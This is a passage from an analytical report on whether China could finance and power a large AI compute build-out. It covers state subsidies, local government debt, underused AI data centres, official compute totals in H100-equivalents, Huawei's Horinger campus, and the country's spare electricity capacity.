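China's leaders could in principle move to AI some of the large sums they spend each year on favoured industries. The two best-known estimates of the total differ widely. DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, in the CSIS report *Red Ink* (2022), put it at at least 1.73% of GDP in 2019, or about $248 billion, compared with 0.39% of GDP in the United States. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, in the IMF working paper *Industrial Policy in China* (2025), put it at about 4% of GDP a year.

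Most of the gap comes from differences in method. *Red Ink* compared China with seven other economies, so it was limited to categories it could measure in all of them, and it used cautious estimates where the evidence was thin. The IMF paper covered only China, over more than a decade, and used company accounts and land sale records to estimate four kinds of support. It put cash subsidies at about 2% of GDP, tax breaks at 1.5%, cheap land at 0.5% and cheap credit at 0.4%. Its estimate for cash subsidies alone exceeds the entire *Red Ink* total.

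Both studies measure a loan's subsidy by the benefit to the borrower rather than the size of the loan. If a state bank lends 1 trillion yuan at one percentage point below the market rate, the subsidy is 10 billion yuan a year. Because a small subsidy can direct a very large sum, neither estimate is an upper limit on what Beijing could channel to AI.

Nearly half of the support in the IMF total consists of tax breaks and cheap land, which the government can't spend on chips. To turn a tax break into money for AI, it would have to tax a factory it had promised to help, probably one that employs many people in some official's district. Moving a quarter of all this support to AI would provide about 1% of GDP based on the IMF's figures, and less than half that based on CSIS's.

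The IMF paper also found that industrial policy lowers China's overall productivity by about 1.2%, because it draws capital and workers into the wrong companies. Chinese officials reject the idea that subsidies explain their industries' success, though that dispute doesn't settle how much the support costs. Li told reporters in June that that explanation was completely wrong and credited market size, complete supply chains and long investment in education and technology.

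### Debts and rival claims

Local governments are the weakest part of China's public finances, and past campaigns relied on them heavily. The finance minister said in 2024 that they had 14.3 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2023, owed through financing vehicles and similar bodies and left out of their official accounts. The IMF, which counts the vehicles' debts much more broadly, puts China's total government debt at more than 120% of GDP. In November 2024 Beijing approved a 10 trillion yuan programme to replace hidden debts with official bonds, which lowers interest payments without reducing the amount owed.

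Local governments used to cover part of the gap by selling land to property developers. Their annual revenue from land fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. That drop of 3.8 trillion yuan is more than nine times the annual cost of the draft data-centre plan. Their net loss was smaller because they had to spend much of the revenue on clearing sites and compensating residents, but it still explains why a city might now hesitate to give an AI company free land and a cash grant.

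Falling prices make old debts harder to repay, because tax revenue and company sales shrink with prices while the debts stay the same. The broadest measure of Chinese prices fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 the NDRC still listed a recovery in prices among its aims.

Banks earn little on their loans. The gap between what they earn on their assets and what they pay for funds narrowed to about 1.4% in 2025, below the 1.8% that the industry's guidelines treat as healthy. A deputy central bank governor said in January 2026 that this gap had begun to stabilize, according to China Services Info's *PBOC cuts rates on targeted monetary tools*. New company loans now carry an average rate of slightly under 3%, which leaves a bank little profit to absorb losses if an AI data centre fails to find customers. In 2025 the finance ministry had to put 500 billion yuan of new capital into four large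 state banks.

AI also has to compete for money with spending demands that other countries face too. Chinese pension funds paid out nearly 7 trillion yuan in 2023, more than 5% of GDP, and the population is ageing fast. The central government's 2025 defence budget was 1.78 trillion yuan, and outside estimates are higher. By late 2025 banks had approved more than 7 trillion yuan of loans to finish stalled housing projects, many of which families had already paid for.

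Computing competes with other infrastructure for funds in the Six Networks programme. The brokerage China Securities estimates that the programme will cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030, as The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) reports. That would be about 3.7% of GDP a year, but spending on the same six sectors was already about two-thirds as large in the previous five years. Computing would get only about 15% of the total, less than either power grids or underground pipes.

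### How long Beijing can postpone losses

China can tolerate these problems for longer than most countries. Its households, companies and government save about 43% of GDP. Capital controls keep most of that money at home, and an individual may buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Much of the savings ends up in state-controlled banks, which can extend a bad loan instead of admitting a loss. In December 2022, a road and bridge company owned by the city of Zunyi announced that its banks had rescheduled 15.6 billion yuan of loans over 20 years, with no principal due for the first ten. Banks could also extend the loans on a half-empty AI data centre.

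Weak demand also makes extra spending easier. China's central bank describes the economy as having strong supply and weak demand, and a country with idle builders and factories can spend more without much inflation. China's goods trade surplus, about $1.2 trillion in 2025, could also pay for a great many foreign chips if other governments allowed the sales.

The cost of postponement falls partly on savers, who earn low interest so that banks can keep supporting weak borrowers, and partly on better companies that might have used the money. Beijing could probably hide that cost for several years if the AI effort took 1% or 2% of GDP a year, because the spending would be less than the annual land revenue that local governments have already lost. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop an effort of that size.

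Spending above 5% of GDP would be much harder to sustain. The Third Front came close to that level for about 15 years, but China then had few pensioners and no private housing market. A Chinese leader would now have to expand credit far faster than today or take money from households and industries that rely on it.

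## The data centres built so far and how well they are used

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to *500 AI Computing Centres Nationwide* (Saige Dadao, 2026). Local governments and state companies built many of them, so they show directly what the party-state gets when it tells officials to build compute. So far it has got a lot of hardware, but much of it is idle and nearly all of it is in sites far smaller than the largest American ones.

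### From eight hubs to a national network

The NDRC fully launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in February 2022 with eight hubs. Four serve populous regions: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Planners expected the hubs in populous regions to handle work that needed a fast response, and the remote ones to handle storage, backup and jobs that could wait.

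In April 2026 the leadership made a national computing network one of the Six Networks. The network keeps the programme's hubs and clusters and adds three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). It is meant to let a company in Shanghai find spare chips in Gansu and rent them as easily as local ones. By September a national service platform had attracted more than 10,000 business users.

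Officials have made more progress in locating the country's chips than in getting them to work together. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July that a live database covered 70% of the country's computing resources, according to IT Home's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). But efficiency drops sharply when one job runs across chips from different makers, as Guo (2026) explains in *Making 500 AI Computing Centres Useful and Profitable*.

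The programme has been more successful at moving computing capacity west than at moving demand there. Western provinces had 32.6% of China's AI computing capacity in June 2026, but Guo cites market estimates that put their share of demand at only 11%. The east had 55.9% of capacity and 74% of demand.

### The official total in H100-equivalents

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to *China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026), a report for the state news agency. The report gives the figure at FP16 (16-bit) precision, whereas H100-equivalents use 8-bit precision.

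Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) equates 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) with 160 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision. That is about 1,975 trillion calculations per second for each H100, or roughly 988 trillion at 16-bit precision. Assuming the officials' figure of 2,185 EFLOPS counts 16-bit calculations, it equals about 2.2 million H100e. It would equal only 1.1 million if they were counting 8-bit calculations.

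| Date | Official AI capacity (EFLOPS) | H100e, assuming 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The June 2025 figure is from *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), the December figure is from *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026), and the latest is from *China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,592 EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026).

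Independent estimates are surprisingly close to the official total of 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips and gets about 1.8 million H100e inside the country. Another million or so that Chinese companies rent abroad brings its headline figure to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's range for that figure is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, but the official total doesn't look wildly inflated as a count of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

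The growth rates are more doubtful than the total. The September 2026 figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total would then have risen by half in the last three months of 2025. IDC, a market research firm, had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for that December, according to Tao. Official figures show China adding another million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, more than the roughly 904,000 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese chip designers had ever sold. Faster domestic production and foreign chips may explain some of this growth, but the industry ministry was also building an automated monitoring system during 2026, so some of it could be old machines being counted for the first time.

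Local totals are hard to reconcile with the national one. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, reported 65.5 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That was 4% of the national total, not much more than an average province's share. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, claims about 120 EFLOPS by itself, based on figures from Lian (2026). Hohhot has very large data centres, but the two governments may also be counting different things. The original programme set its 2025 goal in yet another measure, 300 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision, according to Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025). Chips do far fewer calculations per second at 32 bits than at 16, so the reported 788 EFLOPS at 16 bits does not by itself show that China beat the goal.

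An EFLOPS total also counts all chips as if they could work together. If 2.2 million H100e were spread evenly over 500 centres, each would have only about 4,400. The large sites have much more. China had 52 sites with at least 10,000 AI chips by June 2026, up from 42 six months earlier, according to the state television report *China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Gu and Yang, 2026). The smaller centres still count toward the total, although few of them could help to train a leading model.

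The industry ministry's goal for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 10 million H100 equivalents, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Reaching it requires growth of around 37% a year from September 2026, so the ministry is planning for growth to slow markedly.

### Projects on paper and projects running

Wu (2026), in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*, reports 728.8 billion yuan of investment in AI data centres in the first three quarters of 2026. Only 13.6% of the projects were operating, and 71.6% were still in planning or preparation. The investment figure comes from the research firm CINNO IC Research, but Cailian Press attributes the same sum to the third quarter alone. Wu's version is more plausible because officials expect all computing networks to attract only about 800 billion yuan in a full year.

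Even over nine months, the 728.8 billion yuan is mostly intended spending. If the shares apply to value as well as to the number of projects, projects worth only about 100 billion yuan were running. Signed contracts suggest a similar scale. Between January and July, at least 158 projects had winning bids of more than 100 million yuan each, totalling 113 billion yuan. Private companies can also buy equipment without a public tender, so actual spending was probably higher.

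A long list of unbuilt projects isn't in itself evidence of failure, since Guo puts normal construction time at two to three years. The fastest recent project, in the eastern city of Wuhu, took nine months. Wu expects many of the current projects to open in 2027. HSMC, the Wuhan foundry that never made a chip, is a reason not to count them until they open.

Telecom operators accounted for more than half of the large tenders, and they have a better record than local governments. Guo puts the share of the AI computing market held by China's three state-owned carriers at 28% and says they make a profit on it overall. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing rose 130% in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's rose 95%. When they began building, the carriers already had business customers and national networks, which district governments usually lacked.

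### How busy the centres are

In mid-2025 some Chinese data centres were using as little as 20% of their capacity, according to sources cited in Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. Demand has since risen sharply. Daily use of Chinese AI models grew more than a thousandfold, from about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Keji Sishao's *Beware the Computing Bubble* (2026).

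The most widely quoted utilisation rate for China's AI centres is 36.8%. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that the centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. Commentators were still quoting this rate in November 2026, but it may be out of date.

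CAICT's figure also seems to leave out much of the country's hardware. A chip that is available all year provides 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours corresponds to about 430,000 chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia had sold China nearly 1.5 million of one model alone, the H20, by April 2025. The figure therefore probably covers centres that rent out chips or report to the state, and omits most of what large technology companies run for themselves. Those companies say they are short of chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says hardly a card in its cloud servers is idle. National utilization was probably higher than 36.8%, but how much higher is unknown.

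Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, put average utilization at AI centres at under 30% in 2026. He multiplied the 60% of rated speed that chips deliver while working by the 50% of a full load that they carry, which gives 30%. The 60% doesn't reflect a lack of customers, because no chip runs at its rated speed all the time. Berg and Ho assumed average utilization of 40% for a hypothetical American project, so 30% is poor but less shocking than headlines about 70% of China's compute "spinning idle" suggest. Zhang sells cloud services that compete with the centres he was criticizing.

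"Utilization" can refer to at least five measures, as Guancha (2026) points out in *China's Computing Glut Is a False Issue*. One is rack occupancy, the share of a data centre's racks that contain equipment. It was 71.4% nationally in June 2026, so about 29% of racks were empty, far more than the vacancy rate of about 1% in North American data centres. Guo instead compares the 1% with China's 36.8%, a less fair comparison because the 36.8% measures the utilization of chips rather than space.

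Average utilization hides large differences between centres. Centres that use Nvidia or Huawei chips are close to full, according to Guo, while those with lesser-known brands are mostly idle. The best centres with around 1,000 chips reach 60% to 85% utilization, but most centres of that size that are state-owned or in western China manage 25% to 45%. Even sites with 10,000 chips or more, which usually fill over 70% of their racks, keep their servers busy only 25% to 40% of the time.

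One centre in a western city, with about 1,000 chips, had filled less than half of its racks, and its installed servers were less than 30% utilised. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Meanwhile, a leading AI company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of capacity, according to the Economic Daily's *How to Fix a Computing Shortage and Idle Computing at Once* (2026).

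### Why so many chips are idle

Superiors judge local officials by investment, racks and total computing power, according to Saige Dadao, while customers care about the price and reliability of an hour on a chip. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI in their current five-year plans. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing centre.

Subsidies made some data centre projects look safer than they were. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large centres that use Chinese chips. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, subsidises computing and power and has a 2 billion yuan fund that has already invested more than half its money, largely in electricity and computing infrastructure. Keji Sishao argues that this kind of support attracted investors who knew little about the business and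 built before they had customers.

A centre benefits from compute vouchers only when somebody uses it, and the Economic Daily has called for governments to subsidize users this way instead of builders. But the sums are small. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers. If they cover at least 30% of the rent, as vouchers typically do elsewhere, they can support no more than about 170 million yuan of rentals a year. That is roughly the cost of running five or six centres the size of the half-empty one in the west.

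Weak and mismatched chips are a harder problem. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips and programming tools. Moving a model to another brand takes months of expensive work, and smaller Chinese chipmakers offer little help. Guancha notes that 1,000 badly connected chips can do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones. The government has made this worse in the short run by requiring state-supported centres to use only Chinese chips, even if that means replacing foreign ones in unfinished projects. Saige Dadao describes a western computing park where a new facility for 100,000 Chinese chips had filled less than 20% of its racks.

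Good engineers can raise utilization at some of these sites. The Economic Daily mentions projects that struggled until the chipmaker sent its own staff to tune the software, after which utilization rose above 80%. China presumably has too few such engineers to send to hundreds of centres at once.

Distance from customers perhaps gets too much of the blame for the underuse of western data centres. Guo reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some western centres and Shanghai, against a target of 5. That would rule out controlling a self-driving car, but someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice it. Training AI models doesn't require a fast connection to users. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has attracted several of China's biggest technology companies because it has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing. Its 12.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity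 includes planned projects, but the companies' interest suggests that a remote site can succeed if it has customers before it opens.

Planners have begun to respond. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said in September that policymakers had shifted their attention from building centres to whether businesses could find and use them. The NDRC has also tightened its rules on where companies may build large new centres.

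The 2.4 billion card-hours that went unused in 2025 equal about 270,000 chips working for a full year. In a mobilization, the state could use this idle capacity to run trained models or handle small research jobs, which would free better chips elsewhere. The idle chips would add little to the largest training runs, because they are scattered and many are of poor quality.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

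*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the best outside look at one of China's large AI sites. The site is in Horinger New Area, near Hohhot, and Huawei owns the chips. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, bought detailed satellite photographs of the campus and identified the cooling equipment on and around each building. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power the servers can draw.

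Epoch AI excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had too little cooling for AI servers. The other two together had four finished buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the buildings appeared to be in use. In one photograph, for example, coloured ghost images around the cooling fans showed that they were turning. Epoch AI estimated the power of these three buildings at 170 megawatts, using the local occupancy rate of about 76% to allow for empty racks.

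Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated them by matching each building's opening date with the Ascend models Huawei had been selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Much of that spread could come from wrong guesses about which chips were installed or how many racks were empty.

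Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or about one-eighth at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs for bigger sites and found only two, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed one, but a site as large as Colossus 2 would be hard to hide from satellites.

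Horinger alone had taken about 11% of all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so Huawei is already concentrating its hardware to some extent. By then Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the 910B. Even if all of these chips were at one site, they would provide about 890,000 H100e, roughly four-fifths of the compute at Colossus 2 in the United States. To match Colossus 2 today, Beijing would have to gather about half of the compute in its official total, including chips that Alibaba and its rivals are using.

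Beijing could more easily send new chips to a few large campuses, but those campuses take time to build. Huawei's earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. The next one, with room for 100,000 newer Ascend chips, should open in early 2028. Epoch AI expects the campus to have computing power equivalent to about 141,000 H100s by then, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

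## How much spare electricity China has for AI

China's clearest lead in an AI build-out is in electricity. By the end of May 2026 it had 4,010 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, according to CCPIT's *Balancing green power, grid stability* (2026), a China Daily article republished by the country's trade promotion council. That is more than the United States, the European Union, India, Russia and Japan combined, according to Logan's *China Energy Brief* (2026). China added 543 GW in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF projects that it will add another 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times as much as the United States, as Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) reports.

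The projection already looks too high. It requires an average of 680 GW of new capacity a year, but the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, expects only a little over 350 GW in 2026, according to National Business Daily's *China Electricity Council: New Capacity in 2026 Expected to Exceed 350 GW* (2026). In July the council had forecast 400 GW. Howe and Varadhan (2026) report for Reuters that new solar installations had dropped by 66%, partly because the government ended the guaranteed price for renewable power.

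### Installed capacity and usable power

Installed capacity is what all the country's power plants could produce if they ran at full power at once. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of that maximum. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), a machine translation of the council's annual report. That is an average of about 1,210 GW, or 31% of the 3,900 GW installed at year-end. Wind and solar averaged about 260 GW from 1,840 GW of capacity, or 14%. The true capacity factors are slightly higher because many plants opened partway through the year.

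The grid also has to meet peak demand, which reached 1,508 GW in the summer of 2025 and which the council forecast at 1,570 to 1,630 GW for 2026. Air conditioners keep running after sunset on summer evenings, so a draft government plan aims for wind and solar to have an average reliable capacity value of only 8% by 2030. China had 2,040 GW of wind and solar by the end of October 2026, according to National Business Daily's *National Energy Administration: Installed Capacity Reaches 4,160 GW* (2026). At 8%, those plants would count as about 163 GW of dependable supply.

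Coal plants can run whenever they have fuel, so they provide most of China's dependable capacity. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) puts the coal fleet at 1,263 GW and its average running time at 1,998 full-load hours in the first half of 2026, a capacity factor of 46%. China could therefore generate much more electricity over a year by burning more coal. But on the hottest evening in August, the grid may need nearly the whole fleet, despite the low average.

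### Goldman Sachs's 400 gigawatts

In November 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that China would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres were expected to need (Murtaugh 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*). Analysts calculate spare capacity by subtracting peak demand from the capacity likely to be available at that peak. Goldman's 400 GW equals 25% of China's peak summer demand (Cingari 2025, *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch*).

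China could not safely promise all of that to data centres. Grids usually keep a reserve of at least 15% above peak demand to cover breakdowns and heatwaves, according to Carrier Management (2026). Goldman's analysts treat 15% as critically tight when they assess American grids. On a peak of 1,600 GW, a 15% reserve is 240 GW, which leaves 160 GW of spare capacity for new users. That is still more than the 120 GW that Goldman expected the world's data centres to need.

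Goldman's figures for China's surplus and for the world's data centres may both need revising. If 400 GW is 25% of peak demand, the peak is 1,600 GW, which is what the council expected for 2026. The peak will probably be higher in 2030, so 400 GW would be a smaller share of it, unless Goldman measures the peak differently. The data-centre estimate may be too low, since Goldman separately expects American data centres alone to draw 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025.

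The China Electricity Council's outlook is much more cautious. In July it forecast that supply and demand would balance nationally in 2026 but that some provinces would have little to spare in summer. This is compatible with Goldman's estimate, which covers the whole country in 2030. The council is concerned with particular provinces during a few hot weeks, when an idle plant in the far west can't supply a coastal city if the lines between them are full. It also expected conventional plants to add only about 100 GW in 2026, roughly as much as the rise in peak demand, so the dependable margin would barely grow even as total capacity rose by 400 GW.

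China's grid has met demand so far. Demand broke its record four times in the third quarter of 2026, and the National Energy Administration reported adequate supplies everywhere. The agency was assessing its own performance, but shortages like those of 2021 would be hard to hide. Xinhua reports that the agency expects supply to meet demand nationally in the coming winter, with possible shortages at peak hours in some areas if the weather turns very cold.

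### How much computing may need

China's computing used 196 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026), published in the business magazine Caixin. That was 1.9% of the country's electricity, or an average of 22 GW. The forecasts for 2030 in the table differ by a factor of nearly three. The lowest is from the consultancy Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues), and the highest is from the National Energy Administration, as reported by Xinhua. The Caixin article also gives two forecasts from CAICT, the state research institute.

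| Forecast for 2030 | Electricity used by computing | Average power | Share of China's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | 289 TWh | 33 GW | 2.3% |
| CAICT, expected growth | 500 TWh | 57 GW | not given |
| CAICT, explosive AI growth | 700 TWh | 80 GW | up to 5.3% |
| National Energy Administration | 800 TWh | 91 GW | about 6% |

Some of the gap comes from definitions. Rystad forecasts more than double its own figure for 2025, so its base must be below the official 196 TWh. It also counts only projects that companies have announced. Even the highest forecast implies just 69 GW more than in 2025, less than half of the 160 GW left after a safety reserve. Goldman has presumably allowed for some of this growth already.

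For now, electric cars are a bigger new user of electricity than internet data services. Charging and battery swapping used 81 TWh in the first half of 2026, compared with 49.4 TWh for data services.

### Why China built so much

The surplus is largely a response to power shortages between 2020 and 2022. In 2021 coal became so expensive that power stations lost money at the electricity prices the government had set, and many cut their output. In 2022 drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan. Local governments then approved coal plants as insurance against further shortages, about two a week in 2022 and 2023.

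China may not have needed most of the coal plants it built as insurance against shortages. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* (2025) argues that the country already had enough plants, on paper, to meet peak demand. Provinces that ran short of electricity in 2020 and 2022 kept exporting it because rigid trading rules prevented the grid from redirecting it. Provincial governments could approve new power stations much more easily than they could change those rules.

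State ownership made it easier to build ahead of demand. State companies own most large power stations and nearly all of the grid, and they can borrow cheaply for projects that private investors might reject. The major power companies invested 4.7 trillion yuan in generation from 2021 to 2025, about 2.6 times as much as in the previous five years. Grid investment was another 639.5 billion yuan in 2025, compared with 400 billion a year in the NDRC's draft plan for data centres.

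The government also protects coal plants from the effects of overbuilding. From 2026, eligible plants receive at least 165 yuan a year for each kilowatt they keep available, which business customers fund through their electricity bills. In mid-2026, companies had another 274 GW of coal power permitted or under construction, and had retired only 2.7 GW in the previous six months. This overbuilding is expensive, but it is useful to data centres and other electricity users.

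Slower growth in heavy industry has added to the surplus. The property slump has reduced steel and cement output, according to Agora Energy China's *China's energy transition and climate status report 2026* (2026). National electricity use grew by only 1.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and the council cut its full-year forecast from 5–6% to 4–4.5%. But Yicai lists a cool summer and several typhoons among the causes, as well as the slowdown in heavy industry. Household use fell by 4.9% in the quarter, so a hot summer in 2027 could use up some of the apparent surplus.

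### Power in the wrong place

China already wastes more electricity than its computing uses. Qin and Shearer estimate that curtailment, the wind and solar output that the grid could not use or move, reached 360 TWh in the first half of 2026. That was 26.1% of potential output and nearly twice what Chinese computing used in the whole of 2025.

The government's curtailment rates are much lower, at 8.6% for solar and 9.1% for wind. Qin and Shearer used weather data to estimate waste that plants do not report, so their result depends on a model. The official rates are just below the 10% limit for energy-rich regions, which the government raised from 5%, according to Energy Connects' *China’s Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise*. The National Energy Administration stopped publishing monthly figures by province in March, which makes its totals harder to check.

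Most of the waste is far from the big cities. Qin and Shearer estimate that curtailment over the year to June was around 15% to 30% in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, but below 3% in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui, where far more people live.

China has 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines that can carry more than 340 GW, and about a fifth of the country's electricity crosses a provincial border. But its direct-current lines carried only 52% of the energy they could have in 2025, so building more would solve only part of the problem of moving power between provinces. Coal plants also leave less room for wind and solar from other provinces. A coal plant cannot reduce its output below a certain level without shutting down, and restarting it is expensive. The rules also require coal plants to sell 60% to 70% of the previous year's output through annual contracts.

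Pricing reform could help by making electricity cheap when it is plentiful. Nearly all provinces now have spot markets, where prices change through the day. In May 2026 three large telecoms data centres in Guangdong joined one, so they can do more non-urgent work when prices fall. The coal contracts weaken the incentive to shift electricity use in this way, because they keep much of the supply off spot prices.

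A region with plenty of power can still lack a grid connection where a data centre needs one. Builders can finish a large data centre in 8 to 24 months, according to Zhao and her co-authors, but a substation takes three to five years to plan and build. In Datong, a northern coal city, computing already accounts for 26% of the load on the local grid. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that connecting a data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China". That is fair compared with parts of the United States, where utilities quote waits of several years, but it probably understates how hard it is to connect a very large campus quickly.

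Moving training data west is a bigger obstacle than the delay in reaching users, which is only 4.2 milliseconds between Ulanqab and Beijing. An executive at a computing company told Caixin that sending the data over a network could take months, so firms sometimes transport hard drives instead. For everyday use, a cross-country data connection can cost more than firms save on electricity.

### Computing as an outlet for wind and solar

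Beijing hopes that data centres will use some of the wasted power near where it is generated. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, compares the last two five-year plans for energy. The earlier plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build efficiently, while the June 2026 plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand and calls for dedicated lines to connect it to wind and solar farms. Ma argues that Beijing wants to use up surplus power at home at a time when its clean-technology exports are causing resentment abroad.

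Ma's main evidence is a map showing the largest clusters in regions with high curtailment. The clusters may also be there because of cheap land, cool weather and the government's earlier choice of western computing hubs. The new plan's wording is better evidence of what Beijing wants, but by the end of September local authorities had approved only 12 direct connections for computing, just over a tenth of all the direct connections they had approved.

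Annual totals of surplus wind and solar power also overstate how useful it is to a data centre. A centre full of expensive chips should run day and night, but much of the surplus comes around midday or on windy days. China had 167 GW of batteries and other new storage by September, but on average they could supply full power for only 2.6 hours. On a calm night, a data centre in the desert would still need grid power, usually from coal.

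Data centres could instead move their work to wherever power is available. In a test in December 2025, engineers in Shanghai moved tasks from 104 AI processors to Fujian within three minutes without interrupting service. This cut the load in Shanghai by only 50 kilowatts, which is far too little to matter to a city, but the method might work on a larger scale.

### What a year of Huawei chips would draw

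One estimate puts Huawei's output in 2026 at about 1.5 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus imply roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Rounding up to 2 kilowatts leaves a generous margin for cooling and electrical losses.

At 2 kilowatts per chip, the year's output of 1.5 million chips would draw 3 GW. That is 0.75% of Goldman's 400 GW figure for spare capacity, or about 2% of the 160 GW left after a safety reserve. If each chip drew twice as much power, the total would still be only about 4% of the 160 GW.

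Electricity would not limit a much larger programme either. The industry ministry's 2030 goal is equivalent to about 10 million H100s. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, or 2.8 with a similar allowance for cooling and losses. At the higher rate, the whole target would require 28 GW. Limits on where China can use its surplus might delay individual sites, but chip supply would constrain the programme long before electricity did.

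### Cheap power and inefficient chips

Datang, a state-owned power company, is building solar and wind farms beside a computing park in Zhongwei, Ningxia. It expects them to supply electricity at 0.36 yuan (5.4 US cents at the 2026 exchange rate) per kilowatt-hour, about 20% below the local average. American industrial customers paid roughly 8 to 9 cents on average in 2025, although large data centres negotiate their own rates. Zhongwei is a favourable example, and power costs more in coastal cities.

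This discount is just about enough to offset the lower power efficiency of Huawei's chips, since Horinger needs around 1.6 times as much power as H100 servers for the same rated performance. At these prices, the electricity for an hour of H100-equivalent computing would cost about 11 cents in either country.

American companies are now buying much newer chips. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, as Berg and Ho assumed, four years of progress cut the power needed for the same work by nearly three-quarters. To match the American power bill for that work, electricity in Zhongwei would have to cost little more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Some subsidies in western provinces reportedly halve power bills, but a subsidy that size would only lower Zhongwei's price to 2.7 cents, and somebody else would have to pay the other half.

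The power bill matters less than this comparison suggests, because chips cost so much more. Running all 1.5 million Huawei chips for a year at Zhongwei's price would cost about 9.5 billion yuan, or 2% of the annual spending in the draft data-centre plan. China can easily afford the extra electricity that inefficient chips use, but cheap power does not increase its supply of chips.

China's larger advantage is that it can supply power sooner. An American company that has the chips may still have to wait for a grid connection. Goldman found that spare capacity in the United States had fallen from 26% to 19% of peak demand in five years, and that eight of the 13 regional grids were at or below 15%, the critical level.

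In an emergency, Beijing could also take power from other users. Sichuan ordered many factories to close for more than a week during the 2022 drought to save electricity for homes. Industry and construction used 6.6 trillion kilowatt-hours across China in 2025. Diverting 1% of that would free an average of 7.5 GW, enough to run all the AI chips Huawei would make in two and a half years at its 2026 rate.

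## How many AI chips China can make

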